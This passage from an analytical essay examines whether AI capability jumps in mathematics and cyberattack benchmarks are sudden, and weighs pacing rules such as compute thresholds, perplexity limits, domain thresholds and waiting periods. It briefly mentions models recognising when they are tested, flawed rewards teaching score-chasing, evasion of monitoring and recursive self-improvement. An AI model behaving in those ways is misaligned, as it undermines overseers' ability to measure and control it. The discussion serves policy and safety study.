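Another result concerns multiplying large matrices, which are tables of numbers. The school method takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n matrices. Mathematicians had reduced the exponent to about 2.37, and the model proved that it is at most 2.25. For matrices with a million rows, this cuts the estimated number of steps about fivefold, ignoring constant factors. Those factors matter in practice, and nobody has found a case where the new method is faster.

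### How sudden was the change?

The number of results rose more than the success rate because OpenAI also posed many more problems. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. Two months later, the newer model had produced 372 results from 4,000 problems. In *OpenAI, updated* (2026), a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems to get the first ten results. If so, the success rate rose from 2% to 9.3%, an increase of 1.6 in log-odds. The 37-fold rise in results would then combine an eightfold increase in problems posed with a less than fivefold increase in the success rate.

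Earlier results give a rough baseline. In January 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* described a database of AI attempts at the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems. One or two percent of the attempts had succeeded, mostly on the easier problems. In February, OpenAI tried First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose authors had kept the solutions unpublished. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports the results for public models and OpenAI's unreleased one.

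| Date | Model | Problems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | various | Erdős problems | 1–2% solved |
| February 2026 | public models, including GPT-5.2 Pro | 10 First Proof problems | 2 solved |
| February 2026 | unreleased OpenAI model | the same 10 | 5 or 6 probably solved |
| August 2026 | early version of GPT-6 Astra | about 500, by rumour | 10 solved or advanced (2%) |
| Since August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 68 Erdős problems still open in August | 3% solved |
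| October 2026 | newer unreleased model | about 4,000 | 372 solved or advanced (9%) |

These rates cover different problems, so they do not form a proper series. The choice of problems can matter as much as the model. Leech and colleagues mention that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, five times the October figure. Measured from the rumoured 2%, that rate would be a gain of 3.7 log-odds, instead of 1.6 with the October figure.

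First Proof is the only row that compares models on the same problems, and it suggests that OpenAI's unreleased models were already ahead of public ones in February. But a difference of three or four problems could be chance. OpenAI's result also came from a week of work with human experts, and mathematicians found possible gaps in at least one of the model's six most promising proofs.

Extra computation per problem does not obviously explain October's higher success rate. The tokens needed to find August's ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at Sol's prices, or $200 per solution. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate $100 to $1,000 for each October result. Both figures exclude failed attempts.

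A stronger reason for doubt is that older models can reproduce some of the results. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved an Erdős conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A mathematician then got the public ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to produce the same result, according to an essay in The Intrinsic Perspective. *But Dumbo could already fly?* argues that a claim of increased ability needs controls, in which earlier models attempt the same problems. Without them, a discovery may reflect a wider search, better prompts or a problem that was easier than it looked.

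Reproducing a published result is easier than finding it, since the person writing the prompt knows that a solution exists. In October, a user quoted by Mowshowitz said that agents running Opus 5.5, Astra and Sol had solved some of the newly released problems beforehand, but did not say how many. Those agents would not have had this advantage.

Epoch AI's benchmarks are a partial check from outside OpenAI. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, the score rose from 17% for GPT-5 Pro to 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra eleven months later. Several models came between the two, so this was not a jump between successive models. The tier was also saturated before OpenAI released the October manuscripts, so it cannot distinguish Astra from the newer model. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI had expanded its testing on open problems because its mathematics benchmarks were saturated.

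Astra solved two of the 68 Erdős problems, or 3%, which is close to the rumoured 2% for August. But with only two solved, its true success rate on such problems could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%, a range that includes even the October rate of 9.3%. The 68 may also be harder than the average problem on OpenAI's list, because people and AI systems had already solved many of the easier Erdős problems.

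Epoch AI has also assembled a collection of problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes it as a "denominator" for AI's contributions to mathematics, because a fixed list lets people count failures as well as successes. Running Sol, Astra and the October model on one such list, with the same prompt and budget, would give a much better measure of the jump.

OpenAI has published the approximate number of problems it gave its model, but not the ones the model failed to solve. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked for the failed problems, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Other mathematicians suspect that the model generated some of the questions, which would make its success rate hard to interpret. The model may also have solved more than the 372 problems, because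 OpenAI released only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

The manuscripts are strong evidence that the October model can solve hard open problems, but the evidence that this ability arrived suddenly comes mainly from OpenAI's own description.

### Did better prediction cause the change?

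Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities mainly come from better prediction, and that later training and prompting draw them out. Mowshowitz accepts his account of what happened but doubts that it shows the cause. Log-perplexity and mathematical ability both improve over time, so they would tend to correlate even if neither caused the other.

The timing suggests that reinforcement learning contributed too. The model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had been in training since August 28, according to NDTV Profit. OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement learning run on the same date, according to its account of Astra's development. On September 1, the company was already encouraged by a "step change in performance", according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. Four days is very short for training a new model from scratch, so OpenAI was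 probably applying reinforcement learning to a base model it already had.

Log-perplexity measures the base model before that further training, so it would not reflect any gain from the training. Both explanations could be true, since reinforcement learning may work better on a stronger base. Pachocki does not name the 0.76 model, so it may not be the one that was in training in late August.

The long flat stretch of the graph is better evidence that log-perplexity can miss large gains. Reasoning models arrived between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and in the last 16 months of that period OpenAI's models gained 24 points on Epoch's general index. The jumps in competition mathematics and in OpenAI's hacking tests also happened between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its log-perplexity. In his view, the base model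 already had the potential, because GPT-4 could reason productively in steps and OpenAI built its reasoning models by developing that ability. But a measure of potential gives poor warning if developers can take years to turn that potential into ability, or can do it suddenly.

Some of the flat stretch may be an artefact of a change in OpenAI's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. The change came with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the graph does not correct for it. If the new tokeniser split the same code into 10% fewer tokens, each token would contain more information and be harder to predict, so an equally good model's score would rise from 0.91 to 1.01. A real improvement of that size would then look like no change. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggests that comparisons between companies may need to measure prediction per byte of text, which would avoid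 this problem.

According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, and adds that OpenAI has admitted to using only a small amount of held-out data.

The data are also narrow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes them as a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code. A model's score depends partly on how much code it saw in training, so OpenAI warns that the test is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3. A developer could lower a model's score by training it on more code, even if the model became no better at anything else. Other developers need OpenAI's permission to use the same data, as Microsoft did.

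Equal steps on the scale may not be equal steps in ability either. Some of the text is inherently unpredictable, so no model can reach 0, but nobody knows the lowest achievable score. A fall from 0.82 to 0.76 would remove about a quarter of the avoidable error if that lowest score were 0.6, and half if it were 0.7. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach this limit. We cannot calculate a hidden step for this case, as we can for models with scores on Epoch's index, because we have no conversion between log-perplexity and mathematical ability.

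OpenAI learned that 0.76 was an important level only after its model began to solve the problems. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68–0.70. He does not know what they will be, and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

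## The cases compared, with the average step and other explanations

Average ability rose faster than usual in four of the seven cases, at its usual pace in one, and by an unknown amount in another. The only case in which it changed little was the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where outside testers did not find the jump that OpenAI reported.

The table uses results for released models where they exist. "General" means the lead over the trend is on the ECI, not in the field concerned.

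| Case | Time between models | Domain gain, in log-odds | Average step, in ECI points | Months ahead of trend | Outside confirmation | Changes in test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1, competition mathematics | 4 months | 3.3 (AIME) | 13.6 | 16 (general) | yes | highest computing setting, for o1 only |
| o1 to o3, research mathematics and puzzles | 4 months | 1.7 (FrontierMath), 0.9 (ARC-AGI-1) | 4.4 | 1 (general) | yes, but far below the announced scores | more attempts and a different version in the announced results |
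| GPT-4o to o1, virology troubleshooting | 4 months | 0.7 | 13.6 | 16 (general) | partly | none known |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, capture-the-flag | 3 months | 2.1 | 0 to 3, estimated | unknown | no | up to ten context windows |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, exploiting flaws | 2 months | 2.5 (ExploitGym) | about 5, estimated; 8 on Anthropic's index | 7 (cybersecurity) | yes | none known |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, attacks on real products | 2 months | 1.2 (FrontierCyber) | about 8, unconfirmed | 3 (general), unconfirmed | yes | none known |
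| Early GPT-6 Astra to the October model, open problems | 2 months | 1.6, from a rumour | unknown | unknown | of the proofs, not of the suddenness | eight times as many problems |

### How far the average moved

Epoch AI's ECI scores for OpenAI's main models from o1 to GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus models from Opus 4 to Opus 5 give 13 steps between successive models. The median step is 2.9 points, and the steps range from −0.4 to 5.5. o1's gain of 13.6 points over GPT-4o is more than twice the largest of these. The competition mathematics and virology cases both compare o1 with GPT-4o, so the average rose unusually far in both. o3's gain of 4.4 points was ordinary for a four-month interval.

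Epoch has not published a score for Mythos Preview, but one can estimate it. Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, scores 162.5 on the ECI, and Mythos 5 scored 2.4 points higher than Mythos Preview on Anthropic's own index. If the same gap holds on Epoch's scale, Mythos Preview would score about 160, 5 points more than Opus 4.6. That is about twice what the trend would add in two months, but no larger than the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which took ten weeks.

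Anthropic's index gives a larger gain. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates by eye from the company's chart that the index rose from about 153 to 161, and suggests that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores. However, the improvement also shows up on public tests. Anthropic lists 14 results outside cybersecurity for both models, and the median gain is 1.0 log-odds. By the same method, Astra's median gain over Sol was 0.4.

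Astra was the most quoted example of a flat average because, as Willison noted, Artificial Analysis scored it level with Sol on the day of its release. Six days later, after revising its tests, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra 6 points ahead. The models had not changed, so the tie was a result of the earlier tests. Astra's unconfirmed ECI score also suggests a large gain.

The October mathematics model has no index score, but the rapid improvement in OpenAI's log-perplexity suggests that the average rose too.

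### A threshold in a chain of steps

In a task with many steps, a small gain in reliability can look like a sharp jump. Over 32 steps, raising the chance of success per step from 95% to 98% increases the chance of finishing from 19% to 52%.

These figures are close to what AISI saw on The Last Ones, where Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average and Mythos Preview 22. If every step is equally hard and an attempt ends at the first failure, an average of 16 steps implies a success rate of 95.3% per step, and an average of 22 implies 97.6%. The chance of finishing the whole attack would then rise from 22% to 46%. Opus 4.6 never finished, and Mythos Preview finished 3 times in 10. Both results are below these estimates, but chance could explain the difference. A moderate gain in reliability is therefore enough to explain the first complete attack.

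Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made a general version of this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Earlier researchers had reported abilities that were absent in small models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of these abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under scoring rules that give no partial credit. When they rescored arithmetic answers by how close they were to the right answer, the sudden rises became smooth.

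Jason Wei, who had co-written the paper that popularised the idea of such abilities, replied that all-or-nothing scoring is often what matters. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is no use. Cyberattacks are similar, because a complete takeover harms a network's owner far more than an attack that stalls at step 28. The practical change is still sudden when the underlying skill improves smoothly, but anyone who measures the skill can predict the change more easily.

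Du, Zeng and colleagues gave a different reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained models of several sizes and compared them by how well they predicted text. On some tests, including MMLU and school mathematics, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain value, after which their scores began to rise. This happened even with continuous scoring rules, so the choice of metric cannot explain every sudden rise.

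Much of the Mythos Preview jump also remains when tests give partial credit. On ExploitBench, which gives credit for each stage on the way to a full exploit, Mythos Preview leads even the newer Opus 4.7 by 1.7 log-odds.

In mathematics, o1's jump also remains very large when each problem is treated as a chain of steps. If a typical AIME problem took 50 equally hard steps, GPT-4o's score of 9.3% would imply an error rate of 4.6% per step, and o1's 74.4% would imply 0.6%, almost eight times lower. The gain would be 2.1 log-odds per step, compared with 3.3 for whole problems.

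### Computing budget and test set-up

Test conditions may account for part of some jumps. The clearest example is o3, whose gain on FrontierMath was more than a third smaller in Epoch's test than in OpenAI's announcement, although the change of model may explain some of the difference. Differences in set-up may also explain why outside testers did not find GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's gain.

A limit on the number of turns in a test can also change the gap between two models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench. Sol did better under the standard limit of 300 turns, partly because it used fewer tokens. The gap narrowed when OpenAI raised the limit to 600 turns, so reporting only the 300-turn result would overstate Sol's lead on longer attempts.

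More generous test conditions can also reveal a jump. Anthropic reran Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, with corrected tasks and about four times as much time. Mythos Preview rose from 82% to 92.1%, while GPT-5.4 rose only from 68.3% to 75.3%. The gap between them grew from 0.7 to 1.3 log-odds. The original time limit had hidden some of the stronger model's ability.

The token budget also affects measured trends. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are ahead of AISI's trend in cyber time horizons, but AISI does not know whether this marks a new, faster trend. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI's estimate that time horizons double every 4.7 months assumes a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI allowed up to 100 million on its cyber ranges, and the models' lead over the trend could differ with that budget.

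Extra computation is a poor explanation for two of the cases. In competition mathematics, extra attempts barely helped GPT-4o. In the Firefox test, Anthropic ran Mythos Preview and the older Claude models at the same default effort setting, but it could have written prompts or tools that happened to suit Mythos Preview better.

### Saturation of general tests

A jump can look confined to one field because the tests for other fields have run out of room. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), Stanford's AI Index warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview show how misleading this can be:

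| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMLU, academic knowledge in 14 languages | 91.1% | 92.7% | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| BrowseComp, web research | 83.7% | 86.9% | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 80.8% | 93.9% | 13.1 | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro, harder software repair | 53.4% | 77.8% | 24.4 | 1.1 |
| GraphWalks, tracing links in very long inputs | 38.7% | 80.0% | 41.3 | 1.8 |

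The last three rows show that Mythos Preview also made large gains in fields unrelated to exploiting browsers. Without them, the first two rows and the Firefox results would suggest that it had improved at little besides hacking. Memorised solutions can explain little of the gain in software repair. When Anthropic removed problems that any of the models might have memorised, the lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points at its reference setting.

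Converting scores to log-odds only partly corrects for saturation. On MMMLU, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 92.6% and 93.6%, so the highest achievable score may be close to Mythos Preview's. In that case, the true gain was larger than 0.2. BrowseComp scores also don't reflect a gain in efficiency. Mythos Preview scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 while using about 226,000 tokens per task, compared with 1.11 million for Opus 4.6.

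Saturation affects domain indices too. Epoch AI calculates one for a model only if the model scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the field. As models improve, they score above 95% on more of these benchmarks, and Epoch has to find harder ones before it can compare them.

In the Mythos Preview case, saturation made the average appear to move less and the hidden step look larger. But saturation can hide a domain jump just as easily, as on Cybench, where Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored 100%.

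### Catching up with rivals

Outside cybersecurity, the largest gain Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview was in mathematics. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) has six problems that require full written proofs. On the 2026 exam, Opus 4.6 scored 42.3% and Mythos Preview 97.6%, a gain of 4.0 log-odds. This is larger than both the gain on ExploitGym and o1's gain on AIME.

The exam took place on March 21 and 22, after Anthropic had stopped collecting training data for Mythos Preview, so the model could not have memorised the solutions. Three AI models graded the proofs, and Anthropic used the lowest grade. Two were Anthropic's own models, but the third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no fault in 58 of the 60 solutions. MathArena, which runs its own tests on mathematics contests, had given Opus 4.6 a slightly higher score of 47.0%. Using that figure would only reduce the gain to 3.8 log-odds.

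Yet OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released a month before Mythos Preview, had already scored 95.2%, so Mythos Preview raised the best score among leading models by only 2.4 points, or 0.7 log-odds. Most of Anthropic's large gain over its own previous model brought it level with GPT-5.4.

The jump is unlikely to reflect a lasting weakness in mathematics. Claude models have usually done worse in mathematics than their general ability would suggest, but this weakness had mostly disappeared before Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that the mathematics index of Opus 4.6 was within 1 point of its general ECI. Opus 4.6 may have been good at problems with short answers, which a program can easily check, and much worse at writing complete proofs.

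Catching up with other developers does not explain Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting flaws, because Epoch's estimate of a 7-month lead compares it with the leading models of all developers.

Part of Astra's average step may be a return to trend. When OpenAI released Sol, the model was about 2 points below Epoch's trend line for leading reasoning models. If Astra did gain 8 points, about 2 of them match the trend's rise over eight weeks, and another 2 made up Sol's shortfall. The remaining 4 would put Astra about three months ahead of the trend.

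### Selection of striking results

Developers publish dozens of scores with each new model, and readers remember the most dramatic. Suppose that a model's gains on 30 tests average 0.8 log-odds, with a standard deviation of 0.6 that comes only from quirks of the individual tests. The largest of the 30 gains will be about 2.0 log-odds on average. That is two and a half times the average gain, even though the model has no special strength in any field.

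GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fits this pattern. Its largest reported gain over GPT-5 was on OpenAI's capture-the-flag set, but the improvement disappeared when Irregular used different challenges. This would be expected if the first result depended partly on the particular test, though a weak set-up at Irregular could also explain the difference.

Selection is a less convincing explanation where many tests in the same field agree. Mythos Preview made large gains on ExploitGym and on both versions of the Firefox test, and it was far ahead of other Claude models on ExploitBench. Astra's median gain on security benchmarks was about four times its median gain elsewhere. Irregular then found a gain on different targets. These tests overlap in what they measure, so they are not fully independent, but picking one lucky result out of many could not produce all of these gains.

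Epoch acknowledges that developers may pick results that make their models look good. It tries to limit the effect on the ECI by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether or not they are impressive.

The seven cases are also a selected group. People wrote about them because they were surprising, and far fewer people wrote about Mythos 5, which barely improved on Mythos Preview in most security tests. Epoch's table lists more than 100 models, and without a similar check of ordinary releases, these seven cases can't show how often a domain jump occurs.

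### How closely different fields move together

Models that do well in one field tend to do well in others. Epoch AI compared benchmarks by how similarly they rank models, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same field, and 0.68 for pairs in different fields. One paragraph of Epoch's account swaps the last two figures, apparently by mistake.

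The strong correlation between mathematics and programming scores does not rule out a large jump in only one of them, because it mostly reflects years of general progress. A model from 2026 will outscore one from 2023 on almost any test, and this alone produces a high correlation.

Suppose that general ability varies between models with a standard deviation of 10 index points, because the models come from several years. Each model also has strengths and weaknesses in particular fields, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation between two fields is then 10² / (10² + 5²) = 0.8, about what Epoch found.

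Suppose two adjacent models differ by 3 points in general ability. If their particular strengths are unrelated, the gain in any one field will typically differ from the average gain by about √2 × 5 = 7 points, more than twice the average step. A new model usually shares many of its predecessor's strengths, which makes the difference smaller. If the strengths of the two models correlate at 0.8, the typical difference is about 3 points, still as large as the average step.

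In the same example, among similar models whose general ability varies by only 2 points, the correlation between fields would be 2² / (2² + 5²) = 0.14. Epoch warns of the same effect in its data. METR's time horizons cover models from 2019 to 2025, which raises the correlation with other tests, while a benchmark that covers only recent models may rank some of them differently. Some pairs of benchmarks also had as few as five models in common.

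The olympiad provides a real example. Three leading models from February and March 2026 had almost the same ECI, but their exam scores were far apart:

| Model | ECI | USAMO 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 95.2% |

If such differences exist between rival models with nearly equal averages, they can also exist between a model and its successor when the developer fixes a weakness or adds a strength in a single release.

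### Comparing steps without equal units

Every comparison so far depends on a scale, and Gregory Lewis argues that no available scale of AI capability has equal units. On a thermometer, the rise from 20 to 30 degrees is the same size as the rise from 70 to 80. Measuring AI capability takes two inferences, one from the score to the skill that the test measures and another from that skill to the capability people care about. Both inferences usually preserve rankings, so a model that scores higher on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics. They preserve the sizes of differences only if the score tracks the skill, and the skill tracks the capability, almost exactly, which is not the case for AI.

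Lewis applies this even to measures with a natural unit, such as prediction error or a person's reaction time. Nobody would call someone who reacts twice as fast twice as intelligent.

Treating each extra minute of time horizon as an equal amount of progress gives an odd result. METR estimated 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6, so the step between those two versions would be larger than all the AI progress before it.

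Epoch describes its ECI scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But it adds that other things people care about may not rise linearly with ECI points. Lewis would reply that the intervals are equal only because of the curve behind the index.

Lewis thinks the choice of curve matters little for the overall picture. The ECI correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the same models, so another curve would leave the general trend much the same. But it could change the size of the gap between two neighbouring models, and the hidden step depends on such gaps, so the objection is stronger for sharp jumps than for long-run progress. On SWE-bench, for example, Mythos Preview gained more on the Pro version than on Verified in percentage points, but less in log-odds.

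Several useful findings, such as a reversal of rank, don't require a point to be worth the same on every test. Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.4 on GraphWalks by 38.7% to 21.4% but lost to it on the olympiad by 42.3% to 95.2%. No rescaling of either test can make one model better at both, so the differences between fields are real, even if nobody can say exactly how large they are.

Counts of completed tasks can also be understood without converting them to index points. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws and Opus 4.6 exploited only 15, and anyone responsible for the software can judge what that difference means.

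Jumps can also be compared by how long the rest of the field took to match the new model, which requires only knowing which score is higher. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year and that o1 had the second-longest lead, a little over three months. On ExploitGym, which tests the ability to exploit flaws, Mythos Preview scored 17.5%. Three months later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3% in OpenAI's own run of a slightly smaller version of the test.

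## What the cases mean for rules that limit each step

Developers and policy researchers have proposed four kinds of rule for when a developer must stop and test a model or hold it back. A rule can set a multiple of training compute, a limit on one general measure, a threshold for each dangerous field, or a waiting period. These rules take effect at different times because a developer can track compute and log-perplexity during training, before a new ability has fully formed, while most tests for dangerous abilities can detect an ability only once the model has it.

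### Multiples of training compute

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. If a developer doubles its computing power and makes training twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold. In June 2024 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more capable than its previous Opus model but had not reached the fourfold threshold.

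In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold figure but replaced the three-month interval with six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. The third version of the policy, from February 2026, relies mainly on regular risk reports. According to *What's Happening Now*, an online overview of AI news, it commits Anthropic to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts, but constrains the company much less than before.

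Compute rules work best when new abilities come from larger training runs. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that most planned AI laws were based on the assumption that abilities come this way, at a time when companies were turning to reasoning models. Those models gain much of their ability after pretraining, the initial stage, when a model learns to predict text.

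Better algorithms or data can also produce a jump without extra compute. *Hauke Hillebrandt's shortform* proposes that developers try each new method with much less compute than their last training run, then pause and compare the result with the previous leading model. This would turn one large step into several smaller ones, but an ability that appears only at full scale would still be a surprise.

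Fixed compute thresholds have become less useful too. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 training operations to define a frontier model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than that, including some that advanced the frontier.

### A limit on one general measure

In his November post on log-perplexity, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed common limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. OpenAI's example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's chain of thought. PYMNTS points out that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date.

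OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman adopted the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call perplexity OpenAI's closest approximation of a model's IQ and want to use it alongside other evaluations. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

The main attraction of a limit on perplexity is that it would apply even if a model gained abilities that nobody had thought to test. Perplexity also captures gains from better pretraining methods, which a count of raw compute misses. For this reason, a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute.

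Perplexity does not saturate like a benchmark, since even the best models are still improving on it. But if Pachocki is right that small improvements in perplexity bring larger leaps in ability near the lowest possible score, which is unknown, then equally spaced perplexity limits would allow larger and larger leaps.

Different developers could use a common scale, since Microsoft has already scored a model on OpenAI's data. But Anthropic's scores use different data and units, so readers can compare only the shape of its curve with OpenAI's.

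Perplexity is also an average, so it can hide sudden changes. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* found that a model's overall prediction error falls smoothly during training while its error on individual pieces of text rises and falls abruptly. A lower perplexity therefore may not show where a model has improved.

On December 4 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own pretraining curve and argued against using this measure as a limit. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool but says that it misses much of what makes models capable, that developers can easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

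Kaplan's evidence for the first objection includes four OpenAI models, which he scored on Anthropic's version of the ECI:

| Model | Pretraining log-perplexity | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A perplexity limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same pretraining score but reached 130, 133 and 140 on the index. Kaplan concludes that the measure tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A developer therefore has good reason to test a model that crosses a perplexity limit, but cannot assume that a model within the limit is safe.

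Developers normally want good scores, but a developer facing a limit would want its model to look worse at prediction. It could game the test by, for example, leaving out training text that resembles the test data and teaching the missing skills later.

Kaplan worries that a limit would lead developers to pretrain smaller models and then train them harder with reinforcement learning. A flawed reward can teach a model to chase a score instead of doing what its developer intended. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Anthropic's automated misalignment score (lower is better) fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, its smallest recent model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence that larger pretrained models are safer, because the models differ in more than size. Kaplan also cautions that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

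His objections are strong against a limit on perplexity alone, which OpenAI has not proposed. The dispute is mostly about how much weight perplexity should have. Kaplan wants to combine an index of finished models' capabilities, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors working inside each company would check the results.

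These measures can also be too imprecise for a strict limit. Anthropic's check for acceleration gave ratios from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where it split the data.

### Thresholds for dangerous fields

OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" ratings are thresholds of this kind. They are part of its Preparedness Framework, which was introduced in December 2023 and now covers biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Amodei has proposed a legal version, in which regulators could block the training or release of a model that passed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he prefers this to limits on compute but gives no threshold values, which a qualified agency would set.

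Domain thresholds are closest to the harm a rule is meant to prevent. An ability to break into hardened systems is a much clearer reason for stronger security than a small change in log-perplexity. The thresholds can also prompt early action if a developer watches the trend. OpenAI strengthened its biology safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached the High threshold, and later took a similar approach in cybersecurity.

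The obvious weakness of such rules is that someone has to choose which fields they cover. OpenAI's framework does not cover mathematics, where some of the largest jumps occurred. Mathematical ability is not dangerous in itself, but a jump in a harmless field may be a warning about a dangerous one. Pachocki thinks a burst of discoveries like the one in mathematics could occur in AI research, possibly as soon as 2027.

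The tests also stop distinguishing between models over time, as OpenAI's capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench did. New tests can tell models apart again, but they make it harder to compare a model with its predecessors or to keep a threshold in the same place. A threshold also has little effect unless someone enforces it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that the major developers already test their models before release, and doubts that required tests would have "teeth".

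*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) defends such commitments despite their vagueness. Karnofsky thinks research could take decades to produce rigorous standards, so companies should start with rough rules and improve them as they learn. On this view, critics should look at how often companies revise their rules and whether they resolve the open questions. This defence of imperfect thresholds is reasonable, but it assumes the first mistakes will be small enough to learn from.

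### A waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes a "speed limit" among five principles for AI legislation. The limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. A developer with a much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models. The developer could still use the model for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

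Anthropic has adopted a shorter version. The delay is 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and could become longer later.

A waiting period gives testers time to look for unexpected abilities before the model contributes to another step. It does not make the first step smaller, and the developer already has the new model when the wait begins. Someone must also decide which models count as "much more capable". If they use a general capability index, a jump in one field may not trigger the waiting period.

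Outsiders may find the rule hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work during its 14 days. The line between safety and capability work is often unclear, since better training in following instructions can make a model both safer and more useful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest counting doubtful cases as capability work. They also suggest ignoring activities that use little compute. That exemption would be risky in a waiting period, because a model might need very little compute to propose an important new training method.

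In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose requiring companies to log how they use their compute, and describe how the logs could help verify a waiting period. Their main proposal is to limit the share of compute used for capability research, which falls from 66% to 20% in their example. They estimate that strong audits could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat.

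### The rules applied to four cases

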